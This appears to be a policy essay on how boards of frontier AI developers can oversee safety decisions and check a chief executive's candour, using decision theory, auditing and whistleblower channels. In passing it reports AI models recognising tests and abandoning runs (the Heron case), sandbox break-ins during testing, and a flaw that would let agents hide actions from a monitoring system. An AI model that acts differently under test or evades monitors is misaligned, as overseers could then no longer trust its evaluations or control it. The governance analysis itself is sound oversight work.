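Directors seem most likely to hear in advance about decisions that come with a formal document and a planned date. The table gives the most likely order of events in some of the year's cases, and most of it is inference.

| Decision | When the board or its committee probably heard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Before | The policy required the board's approval |
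| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Before | Leadership briefs the SSC on major releases |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Managers may have withdrawn it before a final review |
| OpenAI resumes cyber tests in July | Afterwards, if at all | Staff had three days and no release was pending |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training | Unclear | Managers could act alone, but had time to consult |
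| OpenAI restarts its largest training run | Unclear | The committee's approval right may or may not cover training |
| OpenAI tells the government about the Medicare access | Unclear | The delay may have fallen between board meetings |

The year's break-ins happened during tests and came from decisions about how to isolate a model, whether to take a strange result seriously and when to carry on. These were the decisions directors were least likely to see in advance, because a board can't approve every test.

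A board could, however, reasonably approve a restart after a serious incident. These decisions are rare, managers have already stopped the work, and waiting a few more days costs money without putting anyone outside the company at greater risk. OpenAI announced on 18 August that its largest run was on hold and restarted it ten days later. That was long enough for the SSC to meet, question the people who had fixed the safeguards and ask for proof that they worked.

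## Can directors judge a chief executive whose safety decisions they cannot assess?

A committee that questions engineers before a restart still has to decide whether to believe the answers, and most directors can't check a safety judgement for themselves. With patience and good records, even directors who don't understand AI can check whether the chief executive has been telling them the truth. Finding out whether the chief executive's judgement is good is much harder, and directors may never manage it for the rarest and worst risks.

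### Trust and trustworthiness

A board that relies on its chief executive for safety wants to know whether he is honest enough to tell directors what he knows even when it is unwelcome, and competent enough to get his estimates of danger about right and act sensibly on them. The best evidence would be a comparison of his past judgements with the right answers, but directors rely on him because they don't know those answers.

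In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, and pollsters can measure it easily. She cites a 2007 British survey in which 90% of people said they trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures don't help a patient decide whether a particular doctor deserves trust. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions while he was defrauding them. Likewise, a board's confidence in its chief executive, even if sincere, is not evidence that the executive has earned it.

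Trustworthiness is harder to observe, because untrustworthy people have to appear trustworthy for their lies to work. O'Neill points out that people usually need to know whether a particular claim or promise is reliable, and seldom need to judge someone's whole character. They can look for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation that bears on that claim or promise. Heron's directors, for example, needed to know whether "all test results were below the thresholds" was a full account of the tests.

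Honesty and competence don't always go together. Heron's chief executive might have told the board about the nine abandoned runs but sincerely and wrongly thought they didn't matter. Or he might have been an excellent judge of models who hid his doubts to keep a launch date. In the first case the board would need a second opinion, and in the second, another source of facts and perhaps another chief executive. Directors who have only general confidence in a chief executive can't tell which problem they face.

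### Five kinds of evidence open to a novice

Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert first. Directors are in this position when safety staff disagree with the chief executive, as two of Heron's testers did when they asked for another fortnight. More often directors hear from only one side and don't know there is a choice to make. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use:

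- the arguments the experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A novice usually can't judge the technical claims in an argument but can watch how each side responds to the other's points. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. A board could have the chief executive and a dissenting tester argue in front of it, which might well have brought out Heron's nine runs. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from practice at debating. Chief executives spend much of their time persuading investors and customers, so they could win the argument against a nervous tester who is right.

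Agreement among experts is worth less than it looks if they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. He makes the point with probabilities. Suppose that *X* thinks a model is safe and *Y* agrees. The agreement is extra evidence only if

P(*Y* agrees, given that *X* thinks it safe and it is) > P(*Y* agrees, given that *X* thinks it safe and it isn't).

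A blind follower who always agrees with the chief executive adds no evidence that a model is safe. Neither does someone who agrees 80% of the time, if that figure is the same whether or not the model is safe. At a frontier developer, five executives who support a release may all have read the same four-page summary, and they all work for the person recommending it. Their support would be stronger evidence if one of them had read the transcripts separately, or had tried and failed to find a flaw in the case for release. A director can find out by asking each executive what they looked at and when they made up their mind.

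Directors can easily check credentials such as a doctorate or a list of well-known papers, but these show only that someone understands machine learning. No university or professional body certifies people in deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. Many of the people who could appraise a chief executive's judgement also work for him or for a rival. Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that in fields where only experts can recognise other experts, people with mistaken views tend to pick advisers who share them. The advice then strengthens the mistake, even if everyone is honest and works hard. A board that chose its chief executive partly for his optimism might choose an equally optimistic outside adviser to check on him.

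Directors can learn about interests more easily than about anything else on the list, since a board knows how many shares its chief executive owns and when competitors plan to launch. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But safety staff often own shares too, so knowing about interests may not help directors choose between them and the chief executive. It can help when somebody speaks against their own interests, and a tester with valuable shares who asks for a delay deserves a hearing for that reason alone.

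Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because some statements that only an expert can judge today will be easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Most people can't work out whether it is correct, but anybody in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Directors can also check some of a chief executive's predictions later, such as when a safeguard will be ready. But they can't check the most important claim, that a release carries an acceptably small risk of disaster, in the same way, because the absence of a disaster could be luck.

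### Can a novice use this evidence?

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a novice can't use Goldman's list to settle a serious dispute, because applying each item takes the expertise the novice lacks. To decide whether experts agree too readily, for instance, a novice must know how much specialists in that field should rely on one another. Even track records can mislead. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. A director may similarly see that a safeguard is in place without knowing whether it was the one the model needed.

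Levy argues that people use such evidence mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. It does little to help someone who starts out trusting the wrong people. This is a serious problem for boards, because the chief executive often introduces directors to the staff and advisers whose word they later rely on.

Levy is mostly concerned with public disputes, such as those over climate change and vaccines, in which the audience can only watch. Directors, however, can demand documents, question people separately and decide in advance which records managers must keep, so they can create evidence that an ordinary novice would lack. Levy would rather improve the signals people use to decide whom to trust than teach novices to choose better, and a board has unusual power to improve those signals inside its own company.

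### Why the chief executive's reports lose detail

Most of what directors know still comes from the chief executive's reports, which can be vague even if he never lies. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why with a model in which an informed person reports to somebody who then makes a decision affecting both. If their interests differ and the report can't be checked, the informed person in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Reports can be more informative when the two people's interests are closer.

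Suppose a model's danger could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the board wants safeguards that match the score. The chief executive knows the score but wants safeguards 10 points weaker. If directors believed the score he reported, he would report it 10 points too low. If they added 10 to correct for this, he would lower it further, so they couldn't rely on any exact score he gave them.

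The chief executive can credibly tell the directors only whether the score, which runs from 0 to 100, is above or below 70. If he says "below", they set safeguards for a score of 35, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", they set them for 85. He wants safeguards 10 points weaker than the directors do, so when the true score is 70 he wants safeguards for 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. He therefore prefers to say "below" when the score is under 70 and "above" when it is over 70, so the directors can believe him. If he wanted safeguards only 5 points weaker, he could credibly report which of three ranges the score falls in. If he wanted them 25 points weaker or more, nothing he said about the score would be believable.

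Heron's slide, which gave "below the thresholds" as its only result, is the kind of report this model predicts. To fix this, directors would have to bring the chief executive's interests closer to their own or make his claims checkable. Asking for more precise figures wouldn't help, because directors couldn't check those either.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of model with one in which the receiver can verify claims, so the informed person can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A sensible board would then treat a missing fact as probably bad news. Heron's directors could have required the same list of results for every model, with a line for runs the model abandoned. If that line had been blank, someone would have had a reason to ask about it.

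### Ten clean reports

Directors should sometimes become less confident in a chief executive who has brought them ten reports in a row without a serious problem, though many would become more confident.

Suppose the board starts out 90% sure that the chief executive is candid. A candid one would report a serious problem in one review out of ten, on average, and one who conceals problems would never report any. The reviews are independent of one another. A candid chief executive would produce ten clean reports in a row about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), while a concealing one would always do so. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that he is candid is now

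(0.9 × 0.35) / (0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 76%.

After twenty clean reports it would be about 52%.

These figures depend heavily on how often problems occur. If a candid chief executive would have something serious to report in only one review out of a hundred, ten clean reports would lower the board's confidence in its own chief executive's candour only from 90% to 89%. Directors therefore need a rough idea of how often problems normally occur, which they can get partly from other developers' incidents. After the break-ins of 2026, a board whose chief executive had reported no trouble that year should have asked how hard his staff had looked for it.

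This example is too generous in treating a single reported problem as proof that the chief executive is candid, because a clever one who was hiding problems would admit to something small now and then. If he did so in one review out of twenty, a reported problem would raise the board's confidence in his candor only from 90% to about 95%. Directors should give more weight to reports that go against the chief executive's own interests, such as one that forces him to postpone a launch.

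### Twenty releases without a disaster

A chief executive can also point to his results. Suppose he has released 20 models and none has caused a disaster. If every release carried the same independent risk *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through all 20 safely would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, directors can't use the record to rule out a risk of up to about 14% per release.

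Doctors have a quick version of this calculation called the rule of three, which comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of *n* patients has suffered a particular harm, the highest plausible rate of that harm is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their patients has been harmed. For 20 releases, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact answer. A developer would need about 300 safe releases to bring the limit down to 1%, and by then the early models would be too different from the latest one to be much evidence of its safety.

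The 14% is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A board that treated it as the real risk would expect nearly three disasters in the next 20 releases and would probably stop releasing anything. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions. They recommend combining the record with everything else that is known, which for a board would include test results and near misses.

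A clean record may also mean that failures went unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on the harms of medical treatments, tells reviewers who find no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In the months before Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins, an honest report to its directors could have shown no such incidents.

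### How many reports to check

A board can have someone check some of the chief executive's reports against the records behind them instead of waiting for results. The next section discusses who could do this without depending on him.

Suppose one report in ten leaves out something material, and the board picks reports to check at random. If checking a report always reveals any omission, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and 22 checks have a 90% chance. If the checker finds only half of the omissions, each check has a 5% chance of finding one, and the board needs 45 checks to reach 90%.

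A board that meets eight times a year and has one report checked for each meeting would need almost three years to complete 22 checks and more than five and a half to complete 45, and the company might release many models in that time. With three checks per meeting, the board could complete 22 within a year. Directors could also have every report on a major release checked and choose only the others at random, so that the chief executive can't tell which routine reports could be trimmed without anyone noticing.

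Random checks may also discourage repeated omissions, even if most reports go unchecked. If the board checks one report in five, a chief executive who leaves something out of ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

Heron's chief executive never knew about the nine runs, so their omission doesn't prove he was dishonest. A checker would have to establish who knew what before the board drew any conclusion about him. The board should also define "material" in advance, perhaps as anything that could have changed its decision, because any four-page summary of a 60-page report leaves out a great deal.

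### What directors can test themselves

Some tests of candour take no technical skill. The simplest is to check whether the chief executive's past statements turned out to be true. The company secretary could keep a dated list of his factual claims and promises, and a director could go through it twice a year. Toner reportedly caught one false statement this way, by asking for proof of GPT-4's safety approvals. The list works only if it contains specific statements, such as "the new monitoring system will cover all internal use by 1 March", rather than ones that would be hard to prove false, such as "we'll use strong safeguards".

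Directors can also measure how quickly bad news reaches them. For each incident, they need the date when a manager first knew about it and the date when the board heard. One report may be slow for an innocent reason, such as uncertainty about what happened. But if serious news takes a month to arrive and good news takes a day, that suggests the company is holding bad news back from the board. Directors should also record who told them first, because if they keep learning of problems from journalists, they can't rely on the chief executive to inform them.

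Directors can also check whether managers stayed within written limits, and whether the chief executive asked for exceptions before he needed them or explained them afterwards. This works only if someone without training can apply the limits. For Heron, that would have required a counting rule as well as the 10% threshold.

The last test is whether safety staff confirm the chief executive's account. A director could ask several of them separately what the report to the board had left out, or what they would have done with two more weeks. The director can use any differences between their answers and the chief executive's to decide what to ask next, though differences don't show that he lied. Under Goldman's condition for independent experts, the staff's agreement means less if they helped write his slide or fear for their jobs, because they would then agree with him whether or not he was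 right.

A chief executive who knows about these tests may try to look good on them. O'Neill gives examples of accountability systems in schools and hospitals that distorted the work they were meant to improve. If directors counted warnings as a sign of candour, he could hide a serious warning among a dozen trivial ones. If they punished him for every warning, he would have the reason to keep quiet that Adams and Ferreira describe. Directors can reduce both problems by judging whether he reported the problems that later proved important, rather than how many he reported.

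O'Neill also objects to giving people evidence they can't use. Hospitals ask patients to sign consent forms that many of them can't understand. The forms protect the hospital from lawsuits but give patients no good reason to trust it. A board that signs off 60 pages of test results is in much the same position as those patients, and its members may learn more from two dates or one broken promise.

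### Does candour show good judgement?

A chief executive could pass all of these tests and still badly misjudge a model. He might report every fact on time, keep every promise and sincerely believe that the nine abandoned runs were harmless. He might be more dangerous than an evasive chief executive, because the directors would stop worrying.

This objection is largely right. Nguyen distinguishes "obvious" fields, where outsiders can see whether the experts succeed, from "subtle" ones, where they can't. Aircraft design is obvious in this sense, because people who know nothing about it can see that planes rarely crash. Judging whether a new AI model is safe enough to release is more subtle, at least unless the model causes a disaster.

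The best reply is that a chief executive's candour lets other people check his judgement. If Heron's chief executive had known about the nine runs and told the board, the directors could have asked two specialists, working separately, how to count them. If the specialists had disagreed, the board would have known that the decision was close. Expert advice on the slide the board received would have been almost useless, because the slide left out the facts the experts needed.

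Directors can also test part of a chief executive's judgement by linking it to questions whose answers they can see. Nguyen notes that outsiders can't assess particle physics directly, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on the physicists. Before each release, a board could ask its chief executive to write down how likely certain events are over the next few months, such as outside testers getting past the main safeguard within 30 days or the next model crossing a danger threshold.

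If the chief executive gave probabilities for ten events at each release, the board would have 200 forecasts to score after 20 releases. If the events he had called 90% likely happened only 60% of the time, he would be overconfident, and a director could see this without understanding why. The directors or the safety staff should choose the questions, since he might otherwise pick easy ones. They should also make sure he can't affect the answers, as he could by giving outside testers less access to the model.

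How well a chief executive forecasts common events is only indirect evidence of how well they forecast rare ones. They could predict ordinary security failures accurately for years and still be badly wrong about the chance that a model will shut down a hospital network.

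## How can a board get safety information that management does not control?

To judge whether a chief executive's report is complete, directors need to compare it with safety information from an independent channel, one the chief executive cannot filter. Frontier developers have opened several routes for safety information since 2024, but many lead mainly to managers or the public, and directors may hear only what managers pass on.

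Directors may be missing a lot of safety information. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The public record doesn't show how many of the alleged incidents OpenAI's directors heard about, or from whom.

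An information channel's independence from management depends on who chooses the question, who sees the raw evidence and who can end the arrangement. The table shows who usually does each for five channels.

| Channel | Who picks the question | Who sees the raw evidence | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meetings with the head of safety | Directors | The head of safety, who describes it to them | The chief executive, unless the board controls her job |
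| Technical adviser | Directors | The adviser, if the board has secured access | The board |
| Internal audit | The chief auditor, under a plan the board approves | The auditors | The board |
| Staff reporting line | Whoever makes the report | Whoever makes the report | The company, unless the law requires the line |
| Outside evaluators | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | The evaluator, within agreed limits | Usually the developer |

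### Private meetings with the head of safety

A board can easily talk to the head of safety without the chief executive in the room. These meetings should be routine, because asking for a special one looks like an accusation. The New York Stock Exchange already requires listed companies' audit committees to meet with internal auditors separately from management.

The head of safety will speak more freely if the chief executive can't cut her pay or dismiss her afterwards. Under EU banking law, a bank can't remove its head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role. No frontier developer appears to have published a similar rule for its head of safety. OpenAI has said only that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will hear regularly from safety staff.

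Heron's head of safety would probably have told directors about the two staff who wanted two more weeks, since she had put their request in her own summary. She might not have mentioned the nine abandoned runs, because she didn't think of counting them as a decision. A director would have been more likely to learn of them by asking, "Which choices by your team could have changed the result?"

The manager of the safety testers can filter the evidence that reaches the board, so directors should sometimes meet the testers themselves. They could also interview senior safety staff who resign. Someone who is leaving has less to fear from the chief executive, though they may have a grievance.

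### Directors and advisers who can read the evidence

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has two AI researchers among its members, Kolter and Christiano. Most other boards would have to hire an adviser with that expertise. American law lets the audit committee of a listed company hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and a board could give its safety committee the same right in the committee's charter. The charter should also give the adviser direct access to test records, because an adviser who has to ask the chief executive for documents will know little more than the directors do.

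An adviser wouldn't have needed to read everything about Heron. The model failed in 186 of its 200 runs, including the nine it abandoned. An adviser who read 30 of the failed runs, chosen at random, would have had about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the nine. A specialist would probably have seen why such a run mattered.

Directors who rely on an expert colleague may defer to that person as readily as they once deferred to the chief executive. If only one member of a five-person committee understands the tests, that member has most of the real authority, and the other four can't tell if the expert is wrong. A second expert, working separately, would reduce that risk.

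### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who researches the governance of AI companies, argued for internal audit as another channel in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and are independent of the executives whose work they examine. Schuett thinks they could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and be a point of contact for whistleblowers.

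The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are listed, does not, but large companies usually employ internal auditors anyway to check their accounts and controls. A board could extend the auditors' work to model testing, which would also help signatories of the EU Code meet its terms on assurance.

Auditors mostly follow a yearly plan, so they might not have looked at Heron in the two weeks before its release. But they could have taken an earlier model and traced one test result from the transcripts to the board's slide. If that model's results had passed through the same hands as Heron's, the auditors would have seen that the margin of error was left out at one step and mention of the dissenting staff at another. The board could then have changed the reporting rules before it considered Heron.

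Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious at a frontier developer, because an auditor trained in accounting could confirm that the testers followed their procedure without asking whether an abandoned run should count as a failure. Lending the auditors a safety researcher for a year would help, although the researcher might later have to return to work for the people they had audited.

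### Staff reporting lines

From October 2024, Anthropic required its Responsible Scaling Officer, who received anonymous reports of breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. Anthropic also promised a separate policy that would protect people from retaliation and send any report about the officer's own conduct to at least one director. The wording didn't mention the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Unless the separate policy covers complaints about him, they would go first to the officer, Jared Kaplan, who co-founded the company with him.

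SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, also requires a reporting line. This duty applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
- a breach of the law's rules on transparency, including those on safety frameworks.

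The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The law also bans retaliation and bars developers from using contracts to stop these employees from taking such concerns to the attorney general.

This is the only one of the five channels that Californian law guarantees, but it would have done little about Heron before the release. The two testers wanted more time and may not have believed there was a "specific and substantial" danger. If they had made a report, the company could have waited up to three months to show it to directors, and Heron would have been released long before then. The chief executive would also have received the report, unless it accused him. Anonymity wouldn't have protected the testers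 much, because he knew the safety team had asked for more testing and could have found out who was behind the request.

A board can get urgent reports without delay by having them go straight to the chair of its safety committee. Persuading staff to send them is harder, especially after dismissals like those at OpenAI in October.

### The Illinois audits and federal pre-emption

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. An audit would come too late to stop a given release, but it could show that a company keeps bending its own rules. Much will depend on who hires the auditor. Since 2002, American law has made a listed company's audit committee, not its managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the firm that audits its accounts. A developer's board could take the same responsibility for its safety auditor and ask for the full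 report.

Congress could override both state laws. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin says this would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He describes the bill as a proposal, so Congress had apparently not passed it by December 2026. He doesn't mention channels for staff to report concerns, and it is unclear whether California's would survive.

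Anthropic supports outside evaluation in principle. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. After criticism of the draft bill, Anthropic also said it would let states set standards for evaluators.

### Outside evaluators before the autumn of 2026

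Outside evaluators have often tested a finished model shortly before its release, on terms set by the developer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about the evaluation (METR, 2026).

Even expert evaluators may not get to test the version of a model that customers use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether the final safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model worked. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked. A board told that outside experts tested a model should therefore ask which version they tested.

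Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the final version aren't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Heron did in nine runs.

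METR tried a broader approach early in 2026 by assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they monitored those models. METR wrote each developer a private report, then wrote a public one after the developers had approved which unpublished facts it could include. Directors could have asked management for the fuller private report, but only if they knew it existed.

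An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how the company monitored its agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

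This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a board would want to know about. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the work ended. It isn't clear whether the SSC received the full report.

### What became of the promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In mid-November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) still reported only that Anthropic had said it would set up its programme. OpenAI had gone further by then, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

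Their terms differ, including on who gets the findings:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. It will give its full findings to the SSC and publish a version from which OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
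- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

The evaluators therefore differ in whether they report to the board, management or the public. Transluce has the clearest route to directors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the SSC if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. This route matters most for findings about internal-only models. Transluce can't publish those findings, so the SSC may be the only body outside OpenAI's management that reads them. It isn't clear whether the SSC will also get full reports from the other three evaluators.

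None of this amounts to the access Altman promised, as Transluce acknowledges. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. NPR reported that Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

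Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI control so much of what is investigated. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

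Directors need less from these arrangements than the public does, because they already have a legal right to the company's information. The SSC could ask an evaluator to investigate a question the committee chooses, such as how often OpenAI's models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. At Heron's developer, an embedded evaluator with the 200 transcripts would have had a good chance of finding the nine runs. But the directors would have heard in time only if the evaluator had been allowed to call them before the release. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December and Apollo's will last four months, so neither evaluator could report in full before 2027.

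### An outside body with binding powers

All these channels leave the decision with the company. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want frontier developers to give some decisions to an outside body. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 and which can order the company to remove or restore posts on its platforms. They say a similar body for AI would need at least:

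- funding that the company can't take back;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
- a clear remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. Meta's Oversight Board uses international human rights law. It has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's own count.

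The power to make binding decisions seems to matter. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan, but members can resign only once.

The comparison with Meta is weaker for access to information. Users know when Meta removes their posts, and they can bring cases to the Oversight Board by appealing. Nobody outside an AI developer knows when its staff decide to resume a risky test. Yoshino and Lemos don't include a right to see internal evidence in their list of minimum requirements, and without that right an oversight body would depend on managers even more than a board does.

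An outside body also couldn't have ruled on Heron within two weeks unless it worked much faster than most tribunals. It might have been more useful if it had already published a ruling, in a case about another model, that a run must count as a success when the model abandons it because it suspects a test. Heron's directors could have applied that rule without understanding the technical argument behind it.

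### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that managers will capture whoever is supposed to check them. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be gentle if it hopes to return. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, and he thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's published protocol covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A board could reduce the danger further by choosing the evaluators itself and giving them a fixed term that managers can't cut short.

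Cost is a weaker objection. Ten auditors at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, about one seven-thousandth of Anthropic's contractual payments for the year from September 2026. The time researchers spend answering the auditors' questions is scarcer than money, and a delayed launch could cost far more than the audit. Directors should therefore save the deepest checks for decisions a company can't reverse.

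Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the two researchers worked under escort on company devices that never left the building, which addressed part of this risk. The worry is a fair reason to redact a public report, but directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so it is a poor reason to redact their copy.

More channels could also give directors more detail than they have time to read. The auditors, evaluators and head of safety could each give the committee one page listing where they disagree with the chief executive and what would settle each disagreement. For Heron, that page might have had two lines, about the fortnight and the nine runs. Evaluators face the same overload. Mother Jones reports that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and handed much of its analysis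 to AI agents, though the team considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Directors should ask how much of a report people checked.

Lastly, managers and testers may become guarded if they know directors can see their work. They might stop writing down doubts, or start settling disagreements by phone. Adams and Ferreira's argument about strict boards applies here, though less strongly when directors have other sources. Directors can help by not punishing people for doubts that turn out to be wrong. They can also rely more on records that nobody has to volunteer. A rule against deleting test records would have preserved Heron's transcripts even if everyone on the team had become more careful about what they wrote.

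## Does closer board oversight make companies safer?

Closer board oversight probably makes a company somewhat safer when the company also has powerful risk staff and metrics that measure the right danger. There is less evidence for two popular remedies, adding a board committee and appointing expert directors.

All of this evidence comes from outside AI. Suppose closer oversight halved a developer's chance of a serious accident, from 10% a year to 5%. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 430 company-years of data with closer oversight, and as many without it, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three developers in each group, collecting the data would take more than 140 years.

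### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks are a useful comparison because depositors and taxpayers bear part of the risks they take, and because the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest listed American banking groups. They scored each one's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six facts:

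- whether it had a chief risk officer, with no other job, for the whole group;
- whether that officer ranked as an executive;
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people there;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The study measured risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, this loss was 5% to 13% smaller the next year, depending on the method. Even the larger effect would only reduce a 4.7% fall to about 4.1%. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it, and better returns.

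A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer may not be the reason it takes fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time. But a scare could lead a bank to hire a strong risk officer and cut its risks at the same time, and they say it is very difficult to separate this explanation from the officer's own effect. Their further tests suggest that changes in caution don't explain the whole link between strong risk officers and lower risk.

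Four of the six facts concern the risk officer and two concern the board, so the study is clearer evidence for strong risk staff than for active directors. It also suggests that companies don't automatically improve after bad experiences. Banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade and didn't strengthen it any faster.

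### Committees that banks had to create

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required American banking groups with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich, used these limits as something close to an experiment, comparing banks on either side of them, and banks before and after they complied. It found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took. Balasubramanyan and colleagues' 2019 working paper found that risk fell after the law passed, so something else in the law or the economy was probably responsible.

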